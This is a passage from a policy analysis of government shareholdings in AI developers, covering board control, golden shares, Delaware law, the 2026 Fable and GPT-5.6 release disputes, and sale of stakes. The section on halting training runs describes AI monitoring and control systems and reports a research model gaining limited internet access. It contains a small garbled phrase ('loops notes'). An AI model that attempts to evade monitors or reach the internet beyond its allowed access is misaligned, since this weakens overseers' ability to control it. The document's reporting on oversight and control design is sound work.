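Sanders's bill directs the commission that manages the government's shares to elect as many directors as those shares entitle it to, which could be all of them or none. Before Sanders released the text, The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported that the government would get "equal board representation at each company", which the bill does not guarantee.

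At a company with one class of stock, a government that owns half the shares would usually elect every director. If private investors own the other half and cast four-fifths of their votes, the government wins each seat by 50 to 40, even when those investors all support the same candidates. Equal representation would need a different clause, such as one giving the government a separate class of stock that elects half the board, with a rule for breaking ties.

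The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also said the commission would use its shares to block harmful decisions. It could do so for decisions that shareholders vote on, such as mergers and charter amendments, because half the votes is always enough to stop them. But shareholders do not vote on whether to train or release a model, so blocking those decisions would take a majority of directors or a specific veto.

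#### Companies with other businesses

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would first have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and the tax would apply only to the separated AI companies. No company with other lines of business could own one of these AI companies or share a director with it, and the AI company could not finance any other business. For example, Alphabet could keep Google DeepMind as a subsidiary only if Alphabet left every business the bill does not count as AI.

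The parent would choose the new company's share classes before the tax applied. If Meta copied its own structure, the tax would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 61 percent to about 30 percent, and the government's half would normally be enough to elect the board. If Meta instead gave its shareholders nonvoting stock and put the votes in a separate trust by contract, the government might receive half the value but no control.

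### The charter changes a government would need

Without a statute like this, the government has to persuade the people who already have control. At Anthropic, what it asks for determines who has to agree:

| Demand | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Regular reports, or a contractual right to approve named decisions | The board |
| A golden share with vetoes written into the charter | The board, then the founders' 50.1% |
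| One director elected by the government's own class of stock | The board and the founders, and the trust if it would lose its majority |
| A majority of the board | The board and the founders, plus either the trust or the employees |
| An end to the founders' 50.1% | The board and the founders, who have a class vote |

These are the approvals that follow from Delaware law and the published terms, but the employees' class may also have a vote on some of the others. The trust matters even where it has no formal vote, because it elects most of the board, which must propose any amendment.

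The contractual route is the easiest because the trust's four directors could approve a contract over the objections of the other three, and shareholders would not normally have to vote. It is also the weakest, since a company can break a contract and pay damages.

Adding even one government seat to Anthropic's board would be difficult, because the trust elects four of the seven directors and would lose its majority on a board of eight. To preserve that majority, Anthropic would have to enlarge the board to nine, with five directors from the trust, three from the general vote and one from the government. The founders would then have to accept holding a third of the seats instead of three-sevenths.

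A golden share takes less from the existing holders because it would not change the number of votes that any class has or the directors it elects. Delaware courts read class-vote rights narrowly, as in the case about Fox and Snap, so the trust probably could not demand a separate vote just because the veto limited what its directors could do. The government should still ask for the trust's consent, because a veto that the trust considered illegitimate could easily lead to a lawsuit the first time anyone used it.

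At the other companies, the list of people is shorter:

- **OpenAI:** The foundation has to agree, because it can replace any director who supports a deal it dislikes. The two attorneys general would probably expect to review a change that reduced its control.
- **SpaceX and Meta:** Musk and Zuckerberg can each approve or reject a charter amendment alone, once their boards have proposed it.
- **Alphabet:** Page and Brin can approve one together. If they split, other shareholders decide.

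Some boards may be able to issue a golden share without a shareholder vote. If the charter already lets the directors set the terms of new preferred stock, they can create a single share with a veto and issue it to the government. The government's lawyers used this kind of authority at AIG to avoid a vote they did not control. This approach would work at a company whose controlling shareholder supported the deal or did not object in time, but at SpaceX or Meta a controlling shareholder who objected could elect a new board.

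The government would also have to look beyond Anthropic's charter. The trustees get their powers from a trust agreement, which loops notes is not public, and the founders' voting arrangements are in the agreement of the company that owns their share. Amending the charter would not change either document. Before accepting a seat or a veto, the government should therefore ask to read both, and ask the trustees and founders to sign the parts of the deal that depend on them.

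## What an owner could order an AI developer to do

Shareholders cannot give engineers orders, so a government that wanted to influence an AI developer's models would have to go through the people who can. If the terms of its stake allowed, it could see safety tests and delay a release. Stopping a dangerous training run would be harder, because the employees who can do it work several levels below the board and have to act within minutes.

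### From a shareholder's vote to a model

At OpenAI, the decision to release a model comes at the end of a chain:

1. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors.
2. The directors choose the chief executive, Sam Altman.
3. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a new model and makes a recommendation.
4. Altman, or someone he names, makes the final decision. (This comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy.)
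5. Engineers release the model or keep working on it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks until it has reduced them, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee sees important changes to the framework, and it can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. An outside shareholder has no vote at any of these steps. A government that could appoint the committee's members would therefore have more say over OpenAI's models than one that owned a fifth of the stock.

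Other decisions belong to other people. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the state wants | Who decides inside the company | What would reach that person | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| See safety test results | Safety staff and executives | An information right, or a director's request | Hours to days |
| Delay a release | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | A veto, or a majority of directors | Hours with a veto, days through the board |
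| Stop a training run | Safety, security and research staff on call | An emergency clause agreed in advance | Minutes with the clause, days through the board |
| Secure or obtain the model weights | Security staff control access; the board would have to approve giving away a copy | A veto on transfers, or a contract for a copy | Weeks to months |
| Get priority use | Executives who allocate computing capacity and set usage rules | A customer contract | Weeks to months |
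| Replace the chief executive | The board | A majority of directors | Hours with a willing board, months if the owner must elect a new one |

### What the four deals would deliver

Suppose the government had obtained one of four sets of terms from an AI developer. The terms modeled on AIG and GM would require the consent of whoever holds the developer's special voting rights.

- **AIG terms:** an emergency loan, staff on site, approval of major decisions that could reduce the company's ability to repay, and almost 80 percent of the votes.
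- **GM terms:** 60.8 percent of the votes, the choice of most of the first board, and a monthly report whose contents the government can specify.
- **Intel terms:** a passive stake with no board seat or information rights, and a financial penalty if the company sells a named business.
- **Golden share terms:** a list of vetoes like U.S. Steel's, rewritten for an AI developer, and one director.

| Aim | AIG terms | GM terms | Intel terms | Golden share terms |
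|---|---|---|---|---|
| See safety test results | Yes, through staff on site | Yes, monthly or on request | No | Only what its director sees, unless the terms add reports |
| Delay a release | Probably, while the company needs the loan | If the directors agree | No | Yes, if the charter lists releases |
| Stop a training run | Probably, but not within minutes | If the directors agree | No | Only if the charter covers runs already under way |
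| Secure the weights | It can inspect security and press for changes | If the directors agree | No | It can block a sale or publication |
| Obtain a copy of the weights | Only through a separate deal | Only through a separate deal | No | No |
| Get priority use | Through pressure or a contract | Through a contract | No | No, unless the company must follow instructions |
| Replace the chief executive | Yes, as a condition of the loan | Yes, through the board | No | No |

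#### Tests and releases

GM's information clause was broad enough to cover safety tests, but a monthly report would be too slow for an AI developer. In mid-2026, OpenAI went from a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a full release in 13 days, so a monthly report could easily have missed the whole process. An AI developer should instead report after specific events, such as the end of a test.

A shareholder with no special terms can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records for a proper purpose, but since 2025 the statute has mostly limited this to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If nobody gave the test results to the board, the shareholder would probably not get them either.

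AIG's approval clause covered only threats to repayment, so a government could not use the same wording to delay the release of a new AI model, which normally brings in revenue. A lender would have a better case under that clause for blocking the delay, since a delay would postpone that revenue. Unless the clause were rewritten, the government would have to use its votes or the company's need for money to delay the release.

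#### The weights

A shareholder owns part of a company but not its property, so holding half of the shares would give the government no right to a copy of the model weights. OpenAI's framework describes encryption, detailed logs and multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights, so an employee sympathetic to the government should not be able to hand them over alone.

The developer's board could agree to supply the government with a copy of the model's weights. But if the government controlled that board, other shareholders could challenge the deal as unfair. The price could be very high, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets. The government would also need computing capacity and skilled staff to run the model, and the copy would be out of date within months.

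An escrow arrangement is more realistic. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests escrow for safety documents and essential model infrastructure when a developer has received public support. An independent party could keep a copy of the weights and release it to the government only if a specified event occurred, such as the developer's bankruptcy. This would protect public services that depend on a model but would not let officials use the model whenever they liked.

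#### Priority use

The government has already tried to get a developer to change its usage rules. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the label barred the Pentagon and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

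A government that held a majority of the board seats could have asked the board to change the policy. It would still have needed a contract to reserve capacity, such as it has with Intel for military chips.

Even without owning shares, the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before others. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that policymakers will consider such measures if a leading developer refuses certain uses. But the rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a model without its usual guardrails is a different product, so the act would probably work better for getting more capacity than for changing what a model will do.

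### What one director can do

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, is now an AI developer with nine directors, one of whom the government chose. It plans to release a model on Thursday. At Monday's board meeting, the government's director learns that the model has failed a test meant to check that it won't help people carry out cyberattacks.

The director can ask the chief executive for the full results. Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records, but if the chief executive refuses, the director has to go to court, which may not rule before Thursday. The director can also propose a delay, but loses the vote 8 to 1. Calling the engineers and ordering them to wait would achieve nothing.

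The director also cannot simply pass the results to an agency, because directors have to keep company information confidential. Delaware judges have sometimes presumed that an investor may see what its representative on the board sees, but a company can restrict this by agreement. Northgate would have a strong reason to do so if the agency also regulated it. The government should therefore get written permission in advance for its director to share safety information.

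If the government appointed a federal official to Northgate's board, a criminal conflict-of-interest law would generally bar that official from working on government matters that affect the company's finances. Without a waiver, the official who knew most about Northgate's model might have to stay out of the government's decision about it.

#### Loyalty to the company

A director can vote to delay a model's release without breaching the duty of loyalty. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. A government director could sincerely conclude that releasing a dangerous model would harm the company and the public.

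It would be much harder to defend a vote to give the Pentagon cheap computing capacity just because the Pentagon had asked for it.

#### Staff who can leave

A board can have the legal authority to fire a chief executive and still fail to replace him, because it cannot run the company without the staff. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days of the dismissal the company had agreed to take him back.

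Researchers might also leave if the government installed its own chief executive. AI developers compete hard for researchers, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. AIG's managers had little to gain by resisting Edward Liddy, the chief executive the government chose, because the company needed the government's loan, but researchers at a financially healthy AI developer could find other employers.

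The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could fall behind if its best researchers left, even if it had privileged access to state computing power. This risk limits an owner most when staff consider an order wrong. Researchers already worried about a model might welcome a government order to delay it.

### Seconds, minutes and board meetings

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, adds that the system covers every research workload in which a model produces output, including those used in training and evaluation. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

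The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to intervene. OpenAI described the earlier stages in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August:

1. Automated monitors look for activity such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up something worrying.
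2. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams.
3. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under these targets, a halt could come about an hour after the first sign of trouble, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of that time. OpenAI has since shortened the process for one kind of emergency by having the system automatically pause a frontier research model's work if the model reaches the internet.

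Shareholders usually take far longer than 35 seconds to act. Delaware generally requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting. A majority holder can sometimes act at once by signing a written consent, but many listed companies' charters forbid it. A board can meet within hours, as AIG's did in 2008, but somebody still has to find the directors, explain the problem and persuade a majority of them.

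Boards are better suited to pauses that last days or weeks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

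A government with a board majority could have prolonged either pause or set conditions for restarting. It could also have protected the computing power set aside for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models. These decisions are less drastic than an immediate shutdown, but a board can make them at its normal pace.

The government could stop a run within minutes only if it had an agreement that let a named official instruct the on-call staff directly. The official would also need to see the company's alerts to know when to call. An attacker who impersonated the official could shut down the company's research, so the arrangement would need the same protection as any other critical system.

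### What the government got without shares in 2026

In June 2026, the US government took one AI developer's models off the market and delayed another's, though it owned no shares in either company. These two cases are the best test of what an ownership stake would add to the government's power.

#### The export ban on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all users late that evening (Fortune, 2026).

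The order came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to get information about conducting a cyberattack. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and four days later it lifted the controls completely. The ban had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

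The government obtained several concessions from Anthropic in that time. The company added guardrails that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it also promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic offered more information sharing and joint research.

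Amazon's large holding in Anthropic appears to carry no votes, but Amazon influenced the release by testing the model and, according to public reports, by taking its concerns to officials. Amazon also provides cloud computing to Anthropic, and the Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators.

#### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch and, at the administration's request, released the model first to a small group of customers on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model fully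 on July 9, after what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Fortune, 2026). According to the Fortune article's headline, OpenAI made many changes during the talks.

Officially, all of this was voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 let developers choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted."

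OpenAI had reason to see it differently. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. The government had shut down Anthropic's models two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, so Altman could easily guess that it might do the same to OpenAI if he refused.

#### What a stake would have added

A nonvoting 5 percent stake would have given the government no extra power over either release, but it would have made the ban more expensive for the government. Anthropic's most recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so every 1 percent fall in its value would have cost a 5 percent owner about $480 million.

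A board seat would not have settled the argument either, because a director would have had no vote in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. The two sides still disagreed about how serious the later finding was.

A veto written for AI would have given the government powers that export controls did not. Export controls regulate access by foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic disabled it for everyone. A developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans. With a veto, the government could have blocked one feature or one group of customers. It could also have intervened before the company trained the model or gave it to employees. Export controls are a poor tool for stopping that internal work unless it involves foreign nationals.

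A veto could also make the process more predictable. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, calls the present system an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". U.S. Steel's charter has no published criteria or deadline for consent, but a veto that included both would answer part of their objection.

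A statute could also create such a right, and would probably be a better way to do so than ownership. It could cover every developer at once, while a golden share would bind only the company that issued it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and fair. The stronger argument for a golden share is that a willing company could grant one before Congress agreed on a statute.

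### A model list of rights

The government already gets some testing and delay without owning a stake, so the clauses on training are the most valuable ones to negotiate. Consent rights are safest in the company's charter, while a contract is enough for routine reports.

The list gives the government no control over a model's answers to users. Kalash warns against letting a public shareholder direct models' outputs or suppress lawful speech, and none of the safety aims requires that power.

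| Right | Terms to ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | The government receives test reports and safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptable) when the company's own reviewers do | The company writes them and may put less in writing |
| Government testing | Testers get each new frontier model up to 30 days before release, with and without its safeguards | Employees may already be using the model, and tests can miss dangerous abilities |
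| Incident notice | The company reports any pause caused by a serious safety alert within 24 hours | It covers only what the company's monitors detect |
| Sharing by the director | The government's director may pass listed safety information to named officials | Executives may tell the board less, and an agency with undisclosed information may be unable to sell its shares |
| Consent to release | Models above a stated capability level need approval; silence for 14 days counts as approval | An understaffed agency can miss the deadline, and the company can call a new model an update |
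| Consent to training | The company needs approval to start or resume runs above a stated amount of computing power | The threshold will go out of date, and the company can split one run into several |
| Consent to transfer weights | The company and its subsidiaries need approval to publish, sell or send weights outside the group | It does not prevent theft, and a court cannot retrieve every copy |
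| Emergency halt | A named official can stop a job for up to 72 hours; staff obey first and object afterward | A mistaken or forged order could stop important work, and the staff might refuse |

The documents in the first row are becoming easier to name in a contract. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI still regards full safety cases as an aspiration, so the contract should also cover whatever documents the company uses in the meantime.

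## Holding and selling the stake

Someone in the government has to vote the shares, deal with the company's requests and decide when to sell. At Intel, this is the Commerce Department, which also rules on the company's export licenses. Its position would be even more awkward at an AI developer, because it tests new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a model did badly in testing, Commerce would have to choose between restricting the model and protecting the value of its own shares.

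### Who should hold the shares

| Holder | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department | Treasury at GM, Commerce at Intel | Voters know whom to blame | The same officials may regulate, tax or buy from the company |
| An independent trust | AIG | Officials cannot simply order a vote | Trustees depend on whoever appoints and informs them |
| A commission | The Sanders bill | It can have a public purpose and publish its votes | Its goals may conflict, and its members may follow their party |
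| An investment fund | OpenAI's proposal | Managers have little reason to interfere in the business | Managers have little reason to support a costly safety measure |

Moving the shares to a different department may only replace one conflict of interest with another. The Treasury doesn't issue export licenses, but it writes tax rules. Under Section 382 of the tax code, a company that changes owners can use only part of its past losses to reduce its future taxes. This limit would have lowered the price of GM's shares when the Treasury sold them. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the Treasury announced that the limit did not apply to companies bought with TARP money, and issued similar notices for Citigroup and AIG. The article says the notices had no legal justification and cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue.

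A commission can include people who care about more than the share price. According to the U.S. Senate summary, the Sanders bill reserves one seat each for an AI safety expert, an expert in managing large funds, and representatives of labor, privacy and public safety interests. The other two members are the chair and vice chair. The bill would also bar the fund from using its money to bail out AI companies. This partly addresses Senator Elizabeth Warren's concern, as summarized by Quartz, that a government that owns part of OpenAI or Anthropic has a strong incentive to rescue it and to go easy on safety rules in the meantime. But Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

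Another option is to own shares without votes. The Treasury bought nonvoting preferred stock in the hundreds of banks that received TARP money (Davidoff 2011). Officials still intervened in the banks' decisions. Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, testified that officials had pressed him not to tell shareholders about mounting losses at Merrill Lynch, which the bank was buying.

For an AI developer, the best arrangement is probably to separate the financial stake from the control rights. A fund could own nonvoting shares, while a safety agency with no financial interest in the share price held the vetoes. The law could also bar the fund's managers from lobbying regulators about companies in which the fund owns shares. A president who can dismiss the heads of both bodies could still coordinate them, so the agency should have to publish its reasons for using or waiving a veto.

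### Suing a government shareholder

Delaware law restrains a controlling shareholder mainly by letting the other shareholders sue. Kahan and Rock (2011) argue in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* that these restraints largely disappear when the shareholder is the federal government, and that federal law does little to replace them.

A companion article on Delaware by Kahan and Rock (2010) gives the example of an investor who owns 60 percent of a lender and 80 percent of a carmaker. The investor gets the lender to make the carmaker a cheap loan that costs the lender $100 million. The investor loses $60 million on the lender and gains $80 million on the carmaker. The lender's other shareholders lose $40 million, and they have a good chance of winning in court.

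Now suppose the investor is the Treasury, which by the end of 2009 controlled both GM and GMAC, GM's former financing arm. Nobody can sue the federal government without its permission, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress has given permission in three main laws, none of which fits this case well:

- **Federal Tort Claims Act:** It allows claims for civil wrongs, but not over officials' discretionary decisions. It is also unclear whether disloyalty to shareholders counts as the right kind of wrong.
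- **Tucker Act:** It allows money claims based on the Constitution, a federal law or a contract. It creates no rights itself, so the shareholders would have to find one elsewhere.
- **Administrative Procedure Act:** It lets a court stop unlawful agency action but not award damages. The Treasury could answer that the TARP law left such decisions to its discretion.

Kahan and Rock think that no rational lawyer would take the tort case for a share of the winnings, though they do not claim that such a suit would always fail.

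The lender's directors are easier to sue, since they owe duties to all shareholders, whoever elected them. They could argue that they approved the loan to protect the company, because the Treasury might withhold a future bailout if they refused. Kahan and Rock found no Delaware ruling that settled whether this counts as good faith. They thought the other shareholders' most plausible option was to ask a court to block the loan as unfair, which would not require proving that any director had acted badly. That has since become harder, because approval by a proper committee of independent directors now protects such a deal.

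#### The fiduciary case against the New York Fed

In 2011, Starr International sued, claiming that the government had taken AIG's shares illegally and that the New York Fed controlled AIG and had breached its duties under Delaware law. Its main complaints under Delaware law were that banks had received full value on their swaps with AIG and that the reverse stock split had bypassed the common shareholders.

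The Second Circuit's *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2014) upheld the dismissal of these claims. Delaware law requires a fiduciary to put the company and its shareholders first, but the New York Fed had a public duty to protect the economy. The court held that federal law therefore displaced Delaware's fiduciary rules. Starr argued that the New York Fed had lost this protection by exceeding its powers. The court did not decide whether the Fed had exceeded them, because Starr could cite no case that limited the protection to lawful acts. Carrier Management (2014) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

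The ruling leaves open whether the government can owe duties as a shareholder in other circumstances. It concerned a Federal Reserve bank in what the court called the "direst financial crisis in modern times". A department that took shares in a healthy AI developer after months of negotiation would have a weaker case for the same treatment, although it would surely argue that national security is as much a federal concern as financial stability.

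The court also noted that the AIG trustees had to serve the Treasury, a separate body from the New York Fed. Spreading control over several bodies can limit political pressure, but makes it harder for a shareholder to know whom to sue.

The law that authorizes a stake could let other shareholders sue when the government uses its votes to enrich itself or another company it owns, for example by forcing an AI developer to sell them computing capacity at a loss. The law should also shield from such suits any good-faith decision to delay a dangerous model, or officials might hesitate to use the power that justified the stake.

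### When the company counts as part of the government

The First Amendment restricts the government, but not private companies. If an AI developer with a government shareholder closed a user's account over a political opinion, the First Amendment would apply only if the developer counted as part of the government.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for refusing his billboard display because it was political. Amtrak's founding law said it was not a government agency, but the court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. A corporation has this status if the government:

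1. created it by a special law;
2. did so to further governmental objectives; and
3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The third condition is hard to meet. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (D.C. Cir. 2017), a contractor claimed that Fannie Mae had ended her work because she criticized how it ran a mortgage program. A federal agency had controlled the company since September 2008. The court still treated Fannie Mae as private because the agency's task was to restore it to health or wind it up, and such control is temporary even if it has no set end date.

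Herron relied on a later Amtrak case, the Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), which gave the "practical reality" of federal control more weight than the label in the law. The government owned most of Amtrak's stock, and the president appointed seven of its nine directors. Congress also required it to run particular services and had given it more than $41 billion over 43 years. The D.C. Circuit said this ruling had not removed the need for permanent control, since *Lebron* had already established that the government's control of Amtrak was permanent.

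None of the four US stakes would meet the *Lebron* test. Congress did not create any of the companies by a special law, and the government did not have permanent authority to choose most of their directors. An existing AI developer would probably remain private under the Sanders bill too, although the bill's fund has no end date. The AI businesses that Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would have to separate are a closer case, because they would become independent companies only because Congress ordered it. But holding half the votes is still different from having a permanent right to appoint most of the directors.

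A developer could therefore be half government-owned and still be free to restrict users' speech. But the Constitution directly binds the officials who would vote the government's shares. If they pressed the developer to suppress lawful criticism of the president, a user could challenge their conduct, even though the company might legally have suppressed that criticism on its own.

Under *Lebron*, Congress can decide whether ordinary federal statutes apply to such a company. A law creating an AI stake should specify whether the public can request the company's records and whether users can appeal when it closes their accounts.

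### Evidence on political interference

In June 2009, Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts called GM's chief executive about a parts warehouse in his state that the company planned to close. The warehouse stayed open. Kahan and Rock list this call alongside political pressure over car dealerships and over lending by government-supported banks. These cases prove that interference happens, but not how common it is or how much it costs.

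Some of the best statistical evidence concerns banks, because researchers can compare loans to similar borrowers. Sapienza (2004), in *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending*, found that state-owned Italian banks charged similar or identical companies interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than private banks did. The discount was larger in areas where the party affiliated with the bank was stronger, which suggests that politics affected the rates and that the discount was not just a policy of helping business.

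*Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) covers more than 90,000 Pakistani companies. Those with a politician on the board borrowed 45 percent more than others and had default rates 50 percent higher. This favoritism appeared only at government banks.

Minority stakes in ordinary companies are closer to the AI case. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared about 1,000 share purchases by governments' investment funds with about 6,000 by private financial investors. Share prices rose after both kinds of purchase were announced, but they rose less when the buyer was a government fund. Over the next three years, the companies that government funds had invested in had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth. The price gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, so the funds' influence may have been part of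 the problem.

The main historical study of the United States gives a more favorable result. Kole and Mulherin (1997), in *The Government as a Shareholder*, examined 17 companies in which the federal government owned 35 to 100 percent of the stock for 1 to 23 years, during and after the Second World War. The companies' performance did not differ significantly from that of private companies in the same industries. With only 17 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but its finding is hard to reconcile with the R Street Institute's claim that state ownership reliably produces stagnation.

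Banks are especially easy to use for political favors because they allocate something scarce to particular customers. AI developers do the same when they ration computing capacity or choose who gets a new model early. A government shareholder should therefore have no say in decisions about individual customers, and the developer should record any official's request on a customer's behalf.

### Foreign customers

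Quartz describes a "Huawei problem in reverse". The US government has long questioned whether the Chinese equipment maker Huawei is independent of the Chinese state. Allies could ask the same about an American AI developer that Washington partly owns.

Intel warned of foreign reactions to its deal, but its total revenue has shown no obvious damage. This is only modest reassurance for an AI developer, because a company that buys an Intel processor does not normally send Intel its data, whereas many users of AI models send contracts, medical records and source code to the developer's servers. AI users can also switch suppliers more easily than Intel's customers can, sometimes to a Chinese model whose weights they can download and run themselves.

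Foreigners lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 even though the US government owned none of the company. They already know that the government can cut them off, so a nonvoting 5 percent stake would give them little new reason to worry. A government seat on the board would worry them more, and an information clause as broad as GM's would worry them most if it covered customers' data. The government should exclude that data from its information rights and publish the clause so that foreign customers can check it.

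### How the government sold its shares

The Treasury sold its AIG shares in six public offerings over 19 months, beginning when it owned 92 percent of the common stock, according to the Washington Examiner's *Treasury sells remaining shares of AIG*. It sold the last 234 million shares in December 2012 for $32.50 each (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*, 2012).

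The Treasury gave up its majority stake in General Motors in a single sale, the public offering of November 2010, which brought in $13.5 billion and reduced its holding from 60.8 percent to about a third. The next month, GM bought back the government's preferred stock for $2.1 billion, bringing the total recovered to more than $23 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *General Motors Repays Taxpayers $2.1 Billion, Completing Repurchase of Treasury Preferred Stock*. The Treasury sold its last GM shares on December 9, 2013.

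Chrysler's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so the Treasury needed a private buyer. Fiat bought the Treasury's remaining stake in July 2011. The government has not announced any sale of Intel shares, although it has been free to sell since August 2026.

| Company | Money in | Money out | Result | Time as shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | $182.3 billion | About $205 billion | $22.7 billion gain | 3 years 9 months |
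| General Motors | $49.5 billion | $39 billion | $10.5 billion loss | 4 years 5 months |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion | $11.2 billion | $1.3 billion loss | 2 years 1 month |
| Intel | About $6 billion by late June 2026 | No known sales; shares worth about $16 billion on November 6, 2026 | About $10 billion paper gain | 15 months so far |

The AIG and Chrysler rows include money that the government promised but did not fully pay out. The Intel row covers only the shares released by late June and leaves out the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had received before the deal.

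A government seller may also know more than its buyers. If officials know that a model has failed a safety test and plan to restrict it, and the government sells its shares before this is public, the buyers will pay too much. Verret's *Treasury Inc* points out that sovereign immunity can protect the government from securities law as well as corporate law. An AI stake should therefore come with its own rule against selling while officials have important undisclosed information about the company.

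### Why profit is a poor measure of success

#### AIG

The $22.7 billion surplus covers the whole AIG rescue, including the loans. The U.S. Treasury attributes $17.7 billion of it to the Federal Reserve and $5 billion to itself. The trust's shares, which had cost almost nothing, went to the Treasury. According to Prost, they produced a gain of at least $17.6 billion, or about $31 a share. The Treasury's other investments in AIG must therefore have lost about $12.6 billion. One reason is that the 2011 recapitalization valued the common stock at $45 a share, far more than the Treasury got for it.

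The surplus also doesn't reflect the risk the government took. If the government had faced a one-in-nine chance of losing the entire $182.3 billion, its expected profit would have been roughly zero. Nobody can know the real odds, but private lenders had refused to make the loan.

#### General Motors

The loss at GM has to be weighed against what would have happened without the rescue. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the country would have lost more than a million jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Government sells remaining stake in GM* (2013). The loss was $10,500 per job if the rescue saved a million jobs, but $105,000 per job if it saved only 100,000.

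The Treasury also cited 370,000 new car industry jobs in a statement reprinted in myAutoWorld's *Treasury Sells Final Shares of GM Common Stock*. This is weaker evidence, because the whole economy was recovering and carmakers would have hired some of those people anyway.

The government's $10.5 billion loss doesn't include the effect of GM's tax exemption. GM had about $45 billion in past losses, which could have saved it up to $16 billion in taxes at the 35 percent rate then in force. Adding that full amount to the government's loss would overstate it, because GM could have used some of its past losses even under the normal rule, and the exemption raised the price at which the Treasury sold its shares.

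The Treasury could have kept its GM shares longer and sold them at a better price. After the public offering, it needed about $53 for each of its remaining 500 million shares to break even, but it got about $32. GM's share price did not reach $53 until January 2021. The Treasury would have collected dividends until then, but the government would also have spent another seven years as both owner and regulator of a carmaker.

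#### Chrysler and Intel

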